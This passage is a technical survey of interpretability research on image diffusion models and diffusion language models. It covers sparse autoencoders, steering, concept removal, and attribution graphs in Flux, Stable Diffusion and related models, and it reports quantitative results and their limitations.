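In *Inject Where It Matters*, Goncharova, Ivanova and Alanov (2026) ran the missing comparison with random blocks for Flux. They edited photographs by copying activations from the original into nine of Flux's 57 blocks, varying only the set of blocks. They also used reinforcement learning to search for a good set, scoring each by 0.15 times the CLIP score minus the LPIPS distance.

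| Nine blocks | CLIP score (higher is better) | LPIPS distance (lower is better) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Flow's vital layers | 26.09 | 0.429 | 3.485 |
| Random, average of three sets | 26.46 | 0.471 | 3.498 |
| Found by reinforcement learning | 26.39 | 0.430 | 3.529 |

The vital layers preserved more of the photograph than random blocks did but followed the new prompt less well, and overall they were no better. They may still be the better choice in Avrahami and colleagues' original method, because Goncharova and colleagues copied a different kind of activation, and only outside the region that the edit should change. Even the learned set had little advantage on 60 photographs not used in its training. It changed them less than any of 50 random sets did, but 20 of those sets had a higher combined score.

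Goncharova and colleagues also object to testing layers one at a time, because a layer's usefulness can depend on which others receive the copy. Trying every combination is impractical because there are about nine billion ways to choose nine blocks from 57.

The best blocks also depended on the goal. When Goncharova and colleagues rewarded the search only for preserving the photograph, it favoured early blocks, the last blocks with separate text and image streams, and some blocks near the end of the network. When they rewarded it only for matching the prompt, it mostly chose blocks in the middle and later parts of the network. The two sets had no blocks in common, whether the search chose three, six or nine. They ran each search only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

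## What do sparse autoencoders find in U-Net image models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on U-Nets find features for objects, parts of objects, materials, lighting and artistic styles. Researchers can add a feature while the model generates an image, for example to give a pirate's face the texture of a tiger, or suppress one to stop it from drawing cartoons. But the features leave part of the activations unexplained, and an edit that works at one denoising step can fail at another.

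### A model with only one step

To train an SAE on a model that takes 50 denoising steps, researchers have to choose which of the 50 sets of activations to use. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) avoided this choice in *One-Step is Enough* by studying SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate an image in one to four steps. In one-step mode, every image position goes through the network once, always starting from pure noise, much as each token goes through a language model once.

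The U-Net in SDXL Turbo has 11 transformer blocks that read the prompt through cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues removed them one at a time and kept the four whose removal changed the picture most: the last one before the bottleneck, the one at the bottleneck, and the first two after it.

The SAEs were trained on each block's update (its output minus its input) to isolate what that block contributes. Suppose earlier blocks have written (3, 0) to the residual stream and the current block adds (0, 1). The output, (3, 1), mostly reflects the earlier blocks, while the update contains only the current block's contribution.

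Each block's update is a 16-by-16 grid of vectors, so 1.5 million captions gave 384 million training examples per block. Each vector has 1,280 numbers, and each dictionary has 5,120 features. The table shows how much of the variation in the updates the SAEs captured with at most 10 or 20 features per position.

| Block | 10 features | 20 features | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bottleneck | 73.7% | 78.8% | Composition |
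| At the bottleneck | 58.8% | 66.5% | Unclear |
| First after the bottleneck | 64.2% | 70.6% | Local detail |
| Second after the bottleneck | 67.1% | 74.2% | Colour, texture and style |

With 10 features per position, the SAEs miss between a quarter and two fifths of the variation, and the missing part could include concepts. Surkov and colleagues used up to 160 in their later tests, which captures more but makes each position harder to interpret. Replacing a block's update with the SAE's reconstruction also changes the image slightly. To avoid this when steering, they added the feature's direction to the original update.

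### What the features do in each block

Surkov and colleagues identified the roles in the table mainly by turning features up and down. In a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, turning off features in the composition block removed string lights and people in the background, or changed the type of suit. Features in the detail block matched details such as buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw. Features in the style block changed the lighting or the texture of the fur and little else. Many bottleneck features matched a recognisable area, such as the lower right of a face, but editing them had little effect. Artists using the model had already nicknamed two of these blocks "composition" and "style".

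Measurements support some of this. For each feature, Surkov and colleagues took 10 pictures that activated it strongly and compared them using CLIP. The average similarity was between 0.70 and 0.76, depending on the block, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for individual neurons and 0.57 for random pictures. In the style block, strongly reducing a feature changed pixels where the feature was active nearly five times as much as pixels where it wasn't. In the composition block, the ratio was only 1.3. (The paper's table labels the two areas the other way round, but its text supports this reading.)

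The labels are less reliable for predicting when a feature will be active. GPT-4o wrote a caption for each feature in the composition block, such as "Yarn and Knitting Textiles", and Surkov and colleagues generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to each caption. On average, the feature was active in at least one part of the image in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% of random pictures. So a picture that activates a yarn feature probably contains something like yarn, but a picture of yarn may not activate the feature. For the other three blocks, GPT-4o's captions weren't good enough to use.

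### Turning a bunny into a pig

To test steering, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as a cute bunny and a cute pig. A segmentation model outlined both animals. They then generated the bunny again, adding the features that stood out most in the pig and subtracting those that stood out most in the bunny. They did this for 296 pairs in nine categories, including changes of object, pose, colour and style. A good edit raises the CLIP similarity to the pig prompt while changing the rest of the picture as little as possible, as measured by LPIPS.

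SAE features did better than individual neurons in every category except deleting an object, where the object often reappeared somewhere else. They also did better than a simple form of steering that swaps the whole update inside the outlines, which also worked well. As Surkov and colleagues transferred more SAE features, the results came closer to those of the simple method. The SAE's main advantage is therefore finer control, because it can transfer part of the difference between two pictures instead of all of it.

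The style block supplied most of the features for changes in colour, material, background and style, and the detail block supplied most of those for the other categories. The composition block supplied surprisingly few, possibly because the two pictures in a pair share their noise and most of their prompt, so their composition is often similar already.

### From one step to many

The SAEs also work without further training when generation takes more steps. Surkov and colleagues report that the explained variance stayed high at every step of SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and at all 20 steps of the original Stable Diffusion XL. The active features overlapped strongly between consecutive steps, although small changes at each step could still add up to a large difference between the first and the last.

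Steering the original model worked best when Surkov and colleagues added a feature to the prompted run and subtracted it from the unprompted run. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the two predictions, so it doesn't amplify an edit that shifts both equally. With a guidance strength of 5, a feature that shifts each prediction by 1 moves the guided prediction by 1 if it is added to both runs, by 5 if it is added only to the prompted run, and by 9 if it is also subtracted from the unprompted run. When the researchers added a tiger-texture feature to both runs, no stripes appeared even at twice the strength.

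These results show that features from a one-step model remain useful over many steps, but finding out when each part of a picture takes shape requires studying a multi-step model.

### Predicting the layout in the first step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found that the features active in the first step predict roughly where objects will appear in the finished picture, even though the model's estimate of the clean image shows nothing recognisable at that point.

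They measured this as follows:

1. Generate 40,000 pictures, and use image-recognition models to name and outline the objects in each finished picture.
2. Give a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active during generation overlaps enough with the object's outline.
3. For a new prompt, look up the names of the strongest features at each grid position, and convert them into an average word vector.
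4. To locate a "church", mark the positions whose word vectors are close enough to the vector for "church", and compare this area with the church's outline in the finished picture.

The bottleneck features from the first step averaged about 26% over 5,000 prompts on the overlap score that Tang and colleagues used for attention maps. If the predicted and actual areas were the same size, about 41% of each would overlap the other. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of generation, but the outlines used for scoring were imperfect and may have hidden later gains.

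This prediction is rough, and Tinaz and colleagues don't compare it with a simple guess, such as always placing the object in the middle. They also left out objects that the recognition models couldn't find in the finished picture, so they didn't test predictions of whether an object will appear at all.

With the noise-free sampler used in the experiment, the starting noise and the prompt determine the picture, so the layout is predictable in principle. The experiment shows that the network works out part of the layout in its first pass, and that a few labelled features are enough to read it at the bottleneck, halfway through that pass.

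### Which edits work early, midway and late

Tinaz and colleagues then steered with the bottleneck features. To move an object such as a dog into one quarter of the picture, they added the dog features at positions in that quarter and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added a feature, such as one for cartoons, at every position. They tried each edit during the first 40% of generation, the next 40% and the last 20%.

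| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Picture closer to the chosen style | Overall change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance performance on the first test is 25%. In the style test, any increase in CLIP similarity counts as a success, so an edit with no real effect would score around 50%. Early style edits changed the composition drastically but rarely produced the intended style, and late ones changed only minor textures.

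So layout seems to settle first and style later, but the contrast is probably smaller than it appears in these results. The layout edits were ten times as strong in the early stage as in the middle one, and the late stage was half as long as the others. Still, the middle-stage edits visibly changed the image without moving the main object. In one case, an attempt to move a large book turned a nearby teacup into a second book and left the first where it was. The style comparison favours the middle stage, because Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features by inspecting the middle SAE and then looked for the closest matches in the other two.

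The early edits also show that the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion can control layout if the edits are strong enough, although Schaerf and colleagues saw almost no effect when they swapped the bottleneck's activations between two pictures. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that they needed such strong edits because information also reaches the output through the skip connections and the unprompted run.

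Surkov and colleagues' results fit the same order. When they steered Stable Diffusion XL during only part of its generation, features from the style block started to take effect later than those from the composition block. They suggest that in SDXL Turbo, which can generate an image in one step, composition, detail and style instead follow one another across the blocks. Tinaz and colleagues expect similar concepts in diffusion transformers, to which newer work such as *D-Scope* (2026) has applied SAEs.

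### What the network recognises in photographs

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024), in *Revelio*, compared layers and timesteps using real photographs. They added various amounts of noise to the photographs and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt. They trained SAEs on the activations at several layers, and separately trained small classifiers to identify what each photograph showed.

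At the bottleneck, features grouped pets by their position in the frame. Two stages later, in the expanding half of the U-Net, many features matched a single breed, and one stage after that they matched textures such as grass. The classifiers likewise named the breed correctly more often from the layer two stages after the bottleneck (89%) than from the bottleneck itself (70%). For broader categories, such as ships and elephants, the gap between these layers was much smaller, and the bottleneck had the SAE features that best matched a single category.

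The best timestep also depended on the task. Telling breeds apart worked best at timestep 25 of 1,000, when the photograph has almost no noise. For broad categories, the bottleneck features were purest at timestep 200. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra noise makes the features more general, but they did not test this.

The classifiers are better evidence here than the SAE scores. Kim and colleagues scored a feature by taking the 10 photographs that activated it most and calculating the standard deviation of their category numbers. The score therefore depends on how the dataset numbers its categories, so a feature that mixes breeds 1 and 2 looks purer than one that mixes breeds 1 and 30. The pet dataset has 37 breeds, so random photographs would score roughly 10. The best layer scored 8.59 and the bottleneck 9.48, which suggests that even in the best layer, most features were far from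 specific to one breed.

These experiments also measure recognition rather than generation, since the photograph already shows a particular breed and the network only has to detect it. The layer where a classifier can most easily identify the breed may not be the layer that determines the breed when the model generates a dog.

### Removing a concept by suppressing its features

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used SAE features to stop a model from drawing specific styles and objects. Unlike Tinaz and colleagues, they trained each SAE on activations from all 50 denoising steps together. They chose one block for objects and another for styles by removing blocks and seeing which attribute got worse. Each SAE had 20,480 features and explained about 80% of the variance with 32 active at a time, so a single dictionary can cover the whole generation process reasonably well.

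To find the features for a concept at a given timestep, they calculated

score = feature's share of all activation on pictures with the concept − its share on other pictures

A feature that accounts for 5% of the activation in cartoons and 0.1% elsewhere has a score of 0.049. At each timestep, one feature was enough for a style, and objects needed about two on average.

The method then changes these features wherever they are more active than usual:

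new activation = γ · (average activation on pictures with the concept) · activation

where γ is negative. If the activation is 2, the average is 1.5 and γ = −1, the new value is −3. Setting it to zero would only remove the feature, whereas this pushes the picture away from the concept. Cywiński and Deja used γ = −1 for every style but tuned it separately for each object, going as far as −30 for cats.

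The method was tested on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. The benchmark uses classifiers to check whether the unwanted concept is gone and whether the model still generates everything else. The table includes ESD and SalUn, two methods that retrain the model's weights.

| Removing | Method | Concept removed | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
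| A style | SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| A style | ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| A style | SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| An object | SAeUron | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| An object | ESD | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| An object | SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

SAeUron had the best average score of the ten methods compared for removing styles. For removing objects it came second, well behind SalUn. After it removed an object, the classifier no longer recognised the right style in nearly a quarter of the pictures. This side effect may be partly due to the large negative multipliers. The method also makes generation about 10% slower.

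The benchmark suits this method because the SAEs were trained on pictures of the same styles and objects they were later used to remove. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, it removed 99.8% of those but only 51% of the rest. A safety filter would need to handle unwanted content that was absent from its training data.

They also attacked the filter by searching for five extra tokens that would bring a removed concept back. This barely worked for styles. For objects, the measured removal rate fell sharply, but Cywiński and Deja argue that the objects didn't return and that the classifier, which must assign an object label even when the picture contains no object, sometimes assigns the removed one by chance. They report that CLIP similarity to the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240 after successful attacks.

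Cywiński and Deja call this unlearning, but the model's weights stay the same, so anyone who can run the model without the SAE gets the concept back. *SAEmnesia* (2025) points out that an SAE trained without labels can also spread one concept over several features, which makes the concept harder to remove. The paper trains the SAE with labels instead, which gives up some of the advantage of not having to name concepts in advance.

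### SAEs on the text encoder

Some SAEs that steer image models never touch the U-Net. *Concept Steerers* (2025) trains one on the text encoder's output and changes the prompt's vector x before the denoising network reads it:

steered x = x + W_D (λ · h)

Here h lists the SAE features of the text naming a concept, such as "nudity". W_D is the SAE's dictionary, and λ sets the strength. A negative λ subtracts the concept. The method removed nudity and violence from pictures while keeping much of their structure and style.

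For the denoising network, this is equivalent to receiving a different prompt. The features can show how the text encoder represents "nudity", but not how the U-Net turns that representation into an image. *SAEmnesia* also warns that working only on the text encoder may leave a model open to attacks that exploit representations deeper in the network.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 in a similar way, using features for attributes such as "elderly" and "anime". The example pictures clearly change, but the measured effect is small. The steered pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the same prompt with the attribute added. Steering also reduced similarity to the original prompt, which was 0.264 for the unsteered pictures. Olson and colleagues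 don't report how similar the unsteered pictures were to the prompt with the attribute, so these scores don't show whether steering brought the pictures closer to it.

Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, was much harder to steer. Many of the features that Olson and colleagues found in it had no clear meaning.

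## Do residual-stream tools work on diffusion transformers such as Flux?

Residual-stream tools work on Flux with some changes. Sparse autoencoders find recognisable features in it, and adding a feature can change the picture, though sometimes only when the prompt already suggests that feature. A newer method traces which earlier features activate a later one, which helps explain mistakes such as Flux drawing a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. So far, this method covers only the first 16 of Flux's 57 blocks.

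### Two streams, then one

Flux.1 has 12 billion parameters and comes in two open versions. Schnell can generate a picture in one to four denoising steps, while Dev needs 20 or more. For a 512-by-512 picture, the network processes 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens, and each token has a residual-stream vector of 3,072 numbers.

Flux's first 19 blocks are double-stream blocks, in which image and text tokens go through separate weights and affect each other only through joint attention. The other 38 are single-stream blocks, which put all the tokens through the same weights.

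After attention, each double-stream block applies an MLP, a small network that processes every token separately. The block adds the MLP's output to the residual stream through a gate:

new x = x + gate ⊙ MLP(normalised x)

The gate is a list of 3,072 multipliers, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Flux computes the gate from the timestep and a summary of the prompt. For a given prompt and timestep, every gate is therefore constant, and the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and the gated outputs of all earlier layers. Many tools for language models rely on a sum like this to measure how much each layer contributes.

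The gate that scales an MLP's output depends on the timestep, so the sum in the residual stream changes from one timestep to the next. If the MLP outputs 2 for some entry, it adds 1 to the residual stream when the gate is 0.5, but only 0.2 when the gate is 0.1. The normalisation before the MLP also depends on the timestep, so a contribution measured at one step may be wrong for another.

### A few directions dominate

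ConceptAttention finds only concepts that a user names. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) looks for other concepts by training SAEs on the residual stream of Flux Schnell, mostly at the end of the double-stream blocks.

Their first SAEs explained more than 60% of the variance, but over 99% of the features were dead, meaning they almost never activated. This happened because a few dozen directions contain most of the variance in Flux's residual stream, which would be unusual in a text model. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1. An SAE that captures the first perfectly and ignores the second still explains 99% of the total, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the second.

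The solution was to rescale the activations so that every direction has the same variance. In the example, ignoring the second direction would then lose half of the total variance. Rescaling reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

*D-Scope* reports a similar problem among 150 SAEs trained on two other diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Some reconstructed the activations well but used only a small part of their dictionaries. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found many concepts.

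Shabalin and colleagues also tried inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which builds a dictionary out of real activations instead of training one. It goes through the data and adds an activation to the dictionary whenever the existing entries reconstruct it poorly. This can take only minutes, and each entry can be traced to a specific location in a specific image. ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size.

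The paper compared how interpretable the features were by showing Gemini 2.0 Flash the pictures that activated each feature most, with the active areas painted blue. Gemini described what the areas had in common, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the description fitted individual pictures. SAEs and ITDA had similar scores, and both generally did better than single MLP neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. The paper shows the scores as histograms without giving averages, so it's hard to say how large the advantage was.

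The test used pictures that activate a feature strongly, so these scores can't show whether weaker activations have the same meaning. The scores also didn't reflect a difference that was clear by eye, which was that the SAE features were more often objects, such as hats and faces, while the ITDA features were more often colours, textures or regions of the picture.

### Steering with one feature

Shabalin and colleagues steered Flux by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream in a chosen area of the picture. This often produced what the feature responded to, but only if the prompt was related to it. A feature for anime style changed pictures made from the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect on pictures made from "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details.

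They steered during only the first five of seven denoising steps, because steering at all seven caused visible artefacts. The SAEs were trained only on single-step generation, where the input is pure noise, so their features may fit later steps less well. However, the SAEs trained on SDXL Turbo in one-step mode also worked over many steps. All the steering results on Flux are example pictures, so they don't show how often steering succeeds.

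*D-Scope* measures this on a set of 1,000 edits, such as making a dress red, though not on Flux. To find the right feature among thousands, it takes the 64 image patches that activate each feature most, converts them to vectors with a model that can compare images and text, and averages each feature's vectors. It then picks the feature whose average best matches the user's words. Searching for "red dress" can find a feature for dresses instead of one for red, so a second version first subtracts the vector for "dress". This version gave larger improvements on average.

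Adding the chosen feature inside the object's outline achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a stronger method that had access to the activations of a picture with the desired change. This is a good result for a single feature, but it is the best of several set-ups, and the researchers chose the best steering strength for each edit after seeing the results. In one example, doubling the strength didn't make a dress any redder but nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture.

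### Telling the autoencoder the time

An ordinary SAE has to use the same encoder for activations from every timestep. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, give the SAE the timestep t and let it adjust each activation before encoding it:

adjusted x = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network learns the scale and shift. Suppose a concept produces an activation of 10 at a noisy timestep and 2 at a late one. A scale of −0.8 at the noisy timestep turns the 10 into 10 · (1 − 0.8) = 2, so the same feature can detect the concept at both timesteps.

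They trained an SAE of this kind for every block of PixArt-α. On new data, the average squared error fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations rose from 0.935 to 0.944. Training an ordinary SAE on a random sixteenth of the tokens in each image raised the similarity further, to 0.962, but didn't reduce the squared error. Using the timestep therefore helps, but the choice of training data can matter as much.

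Huang and colleagues also replaced activations in Flux Dev with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the effect on the generated images. All the scores except FID measure whether objects have the attributes specified in the prompt.

| Activations in Flux Dev | FID (lower is better) | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.09 | 0.612 | 0.583 | 0.480 |
| Rebuilt by an ordinary SAE | 10.18 | 0.489 | 0.441 | 0.432 |
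| Rebuilt by TIDE | 10.13 | 0.549 | 0.505 | 0.453 |

All the scores for matching the prompt fell, although the TIDE paper describes them as close to the original or slightly better. The colour score dropped by 20% with the ordinary SAE and by 10% with TIDE, while FID barely changed. So the pictures still look good, but the SAE has lost some information about which colour belongs to which object. TIDE, which gives the SAE the timestep, roughly halves that loss.

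In PixArt-α, replacing activations in the fourth block harmed the images much more than replacing them in blocks near the end. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the later blocks contain richer meanings. A simpler explanation is that an early error passes through more blocks, so it has more chance to grow.

TIDE's features include "near", "far" and "shadow", along with objects and their parts, such as an eagle's beak. The researchers edited these features to make a boy look older and to remove the ornament from a Rococo building. They show these edits as examples. In an earlier version of the work, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that edits in complex scenes are still not high quality.

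### Tracing a feature back to its causes

An SAE feature for red can show where a picture contains red, but not why the model produced that colour. To find out, researchers need to trace the feature back through earlier layers. This is hard because a feature's effect on an MLP's output depends on the rest of that MLP's input.

In DifFRACT, Mazur and colleagues solved this with transcoders, which other researchers had developed for language models. Whereas an SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input:

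z = ReLU(W_in x + b),  predicted output = W_out z + c

Here z lists how active each feature is. Every feature has one direction that determines when it activates and another that it adds to the MLP's output. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders on Flux Schnell, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features.

They gave the transcoders the timestep in the same way as TIDE, then retrained some in two blocks without it. Removing the timestep made almost no difference in the image stream. In the text stream, it roughly doubled the error in one block, and in the other the transcoder needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features to reach a similar error.

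They also trained SAEs with the same design on the MLP outputs of three blocks. With the same number of active features, the transcoders matched or slightly exceeded the SAEs' accuracy in both streams, so being able to trace causes doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

To trace a feature, Mazur and colleagues run the model once on a prompt and make three changes at the timestep they want to study:

1. They freeze the attention weights, so each token keeps taking information from the same places.
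2. They freeze the number that each normalisation step divides by.
3. They replace each MLP with its transcoder and add back the transcoder's error on this input.

For this prompt and timestep, the result is the same as before, apart from rounding. But the path from one feature to another is now linear, so the input to a later feature splits exactly into contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors and the starting vectors, plus a constant. ("Input" here means the feature's value before the ReLU.) The contribution of one earlier feature is

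contribution = z · [(g ⊙ gate) · d]

where z is the earlier feature's activation and d is the direction it adds. The gate is the one for its block. The gradient g gives the change in the later feature's input for a small change in the residual stream just after that block.

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, the gate is (0.5, 1) and g is (2, 1), so g ⊙ gate is (1, 1). The prompt is "a white stop sign", and the later feature is one for red in the image. Each text token has its own g, but for simplicity we use the same g for all of them here.

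| Source | Activation z | Direction d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text feature for red things, active on "stop sign" | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4 · 1.4 = 5.6 |
| Text feature for white | 2 | (−0.8, −0.6) | 2 · (−1.4) = −2.8 |
| Errors and starting vectors | | | 0.7 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 |
| Total input to the red feature | | | 2.5 |

The total is positive, so the red feature is active even though the prompt specifies white. Without the first contribution, the total would be −3.1 and the feature would be off.

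Mazur and colleagues then repeat the calculation for the most influential sources, and for the sources of those, to build an attribution graph. They stop after 1,000 calculations, merge copies of the same feature at different positions and remove weak connections. The typical graph for an image feature still has about 310 nodes and 16,000 connections.

The split is exact only because it includes the transcoder errors. In the finished graphs, features accounted for 84% of the input to text features but only 46% for image features. For image features, another 30% came from transcoder errors and from features that the search did not trace in the time available.

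A graph could also be consistent with the frozen model but wrong about the original. To check, Mazur and colleagues removed influential features from the original model one at a time and measured the effect on other features in the graph. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. They cite an average of 0.72 from a similar test on a language model, so the graphs of image features are nearly as accurate.

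### From the prompt to the image

Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 image features at each of Schnell's four denoising steps. At the first step, 90% of the total connection strength came from the text stream, but by the last step, 95% came from the image stream. They repeated the test on Flux Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at steps with similar amounts of noise. The table shows the image stream's share of the total connection strength.

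| Noise level | Flux Schnell | Flux Dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 10% | 22% | 9% |
| About 75% | 71% | 80% | 31% |
| About 50% | 89% | 89% | 44% |
| About 25% | 95% | 94% | 64% |

The low starting share is expected because the image contains only noise at that point. In both versions of Flux, the image stream already dominates by the second measurement, while in Stable Diffusion 3.5 the change is slower and only about half complete by the last measurement. Much of the remaining text influence there comes directly from the prompt's starting vectors rather than from text features.

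An intervention on Schnell confirms that timing matters. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of 36 pictures, while suppressing them equally strongly during the last two steps removed it from none. A steering method that edits the text stream therefore has to act early, and an edit may fail simply because it came too late.

The features also change with depth. In an early block, text features responded to phrases such as "crochet teddy bear", and image features to edges and patches of colour. In a middle block, image features responded to bicycles, cats' eyes, shadows and reflections. By the end of the double-stream blocks, most of the inspected text features responded to the marker at the end of the prompt. The researchers suggest that the text stream has passed most of its content to the image by then. They chose the features to inspect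 using a score that favours strong and fairly frequent activation, so the sample isn't representative.

### Making the stop sign white

Flux often fails to follow prompts that ask for unusual colours. When prompted for a white stop sign, a black ladybird or a blue pomegranate, it tends to draw a red one. In the graph for the red image feature, Mazur and colleagues found that text features associated with red objects outweighed those for the requested colour.

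They tried to correct this by multiplying the activations of chosen features by −80. Doing this to the red image feature alone fixed fewer than half of the pictures. When they also suppressed three text features from the graph, at least 26 of 30 pictures had the right colour for each of the three prompts.

Suppressing any four features might work better than suppressing one. So Mazur and colleagues kept the red feature and compared different ways of choosing the other three, using eight prompts and 30 pictures for each.

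| Other features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression at all | 36% | 63% | 1% |
| None, only the red feature | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Three most active on the prompt | 64% | 35% | 0% |
| Three that best separate the prompt from a neutral one | 23% | 1% | 76% |
| Three that are most often active together with the red feature | 77% | 2% | 22% |
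| Three from the graph | 82% | 4% | 14% |

Choosing features with the graph worked only slightly better than choosing features that are often active together, and the difference in getting the colour right wasn't statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed fewer objects. Nearly all of their failures came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, where they destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures. The model may tie red so closely to strawberries that suppressing red also removes the strawberry.

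The advantage was clearer on Flux Dev. Among pictures that were originally red, the graph's features produced the requested colour 82% of the time and destroyed 7% of the objects, compared with 63% and 31% for features that are often active together. The graph's features also did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at 66% and 33% compared with 41% and 58%, but they still destroyed too many objects to be a practical fix.

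### How reliable are the labels?

Mazur and colleagues used blind labelling in ten of the Schnell experiments, because a researcher who knows which pictures should show the intended change might be too generous when judging whether a stop sign is white or an object is still recognisable. Annotators saw the prompt, the original picture and the changed one, and answered a fixed question without knowing which edit had produced the change. They labelled 4,099 pairs in total.

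Five experiments had three annotators, who agreed well with one another. The other five, including the colour experiment, had only one. A vision-language model then labelled all ten again, and the direction of every comparison stayed the same. But in the colour experiment, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 8 percentage points to 2.5, which wasn't significant. The vision-language model provided all the labels for Flux Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

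In another experiment, the result depended heavily on whether annotators or a vision-language model labeled the pictures. The graph for a baseball-bat feature included related text features for words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing these related features usually left a plain wooden stick, while suppressing the features for "baseball bat" itself more often replaced or removed the object. When the related features were suppressed, annotators judged that the bat had kept its shape but lost its identity in 88% of the pictures. The figure from the vision-language model's labels was 38%, because the model still labeled many of the sticks as bats.

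A graph can reveal the related features, which a search for features active on the words "baseball bat" would miss. It can also reveal features that suppress a concept. On prompts for a dog, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that suppresses cat features. Removing the dog features alone produced a cat in one of 36 pictures, while also inverting the cat suppressor produced a cat in 13 of them. The two edits used different strengths, so the suppressor may not explain the whole difference.

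### Where tracing fails

A correct feature in the text stream doesn't always affect the picture. For "a room without a cat", Mazur and colleagues found text features for emptiness that responded to "without", but amplifying them only raised the share of pictures with no cat from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. The model seems to represent the negation without using it to keep the cat out.

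Steering the number of objects failed in a different way. On prompts asking for five objects, the model drew 5.3 on average. Amplifying the features for "three" lowered this to 4.3 and amplifying those for "seven" raised it to 8.1, but amplifying those for "five" raised it to 6.4. Features for larger numbers produced more objects but did not set an exact number, so a feature's label can be a poor guide to the effect of steering with it.

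Each graph explains the input to one feature at one position and one denoising step, rather than a whole picture. Building one takes about 40 minutes on an H100. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model attends to those tokens. It also leaves out the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks. The effects of an intervention still pass through those blocks before reaching the final picture, so the graph can only partly explain how the picture changes.

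The successful examples also came from an exploratory search. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and looked at 50 to 100 nodes in each. They kept a graph if it suggested an idea they could test, whether or not the test later worked. This makes the results more credible than if they had kept only the successes. But the search doesn't show how often a graph of a randomly chosen feature explains anything useful.

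## Do sparse autoencoders and steering carry over to diffusion language models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and steering both carry over to diffusion language models, once researchers decide how to treat masked tokens. SAEs find recognisable features in Dream and LLaDA, and adding a feature during generation brings its concept into the text. The evidence that steering works better in these models than in autoregressive ones is weak. In one comparison, simply biasing the choice of words worked better than editing activations.

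The main study is *DLM-Scope*, from February 2026. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on two diffusion models and two similar autoregressive models. They compared Dream-7B with Qwen-2.5-7B, which supplied Dream's initial weights, and LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B. They trained SAEs at six layers of each model, two near the start, two in the middle and two near the end. Each SAE has about 16,000 features and was trained on 150 million tokens.

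### Blanks and visible words

An autoregressive model computes every activation at a position whose word is already in its input. A masked diffusion model also computes activations at blanks, where they represent a prediction of the missing word rather than a known word in its context. An SAE trained on one kind of activation might represent the other poorly, which is why blanks and visible words have separate SAEs.

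GPT-4o-mini labeled each feature by describing what it responded to, then predicted which of a set of new texts would activate it. The predictions were correct for all the texts for a feature that detects the letters "ht", and for about 13 of 14 for one that detects the Internet of Things. GPT-4o-mini described another feature as responding to the letter "e" and predicted that all 14 texts would activate it, but only four did.

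These scores are less impressive than they look. In each published example, four of the 14 texts activated the feature, so a judge that always answered "none" would be right about the other 10, or 71%. A feature described as detecting single-letter variables in mathematics also scored 71%.

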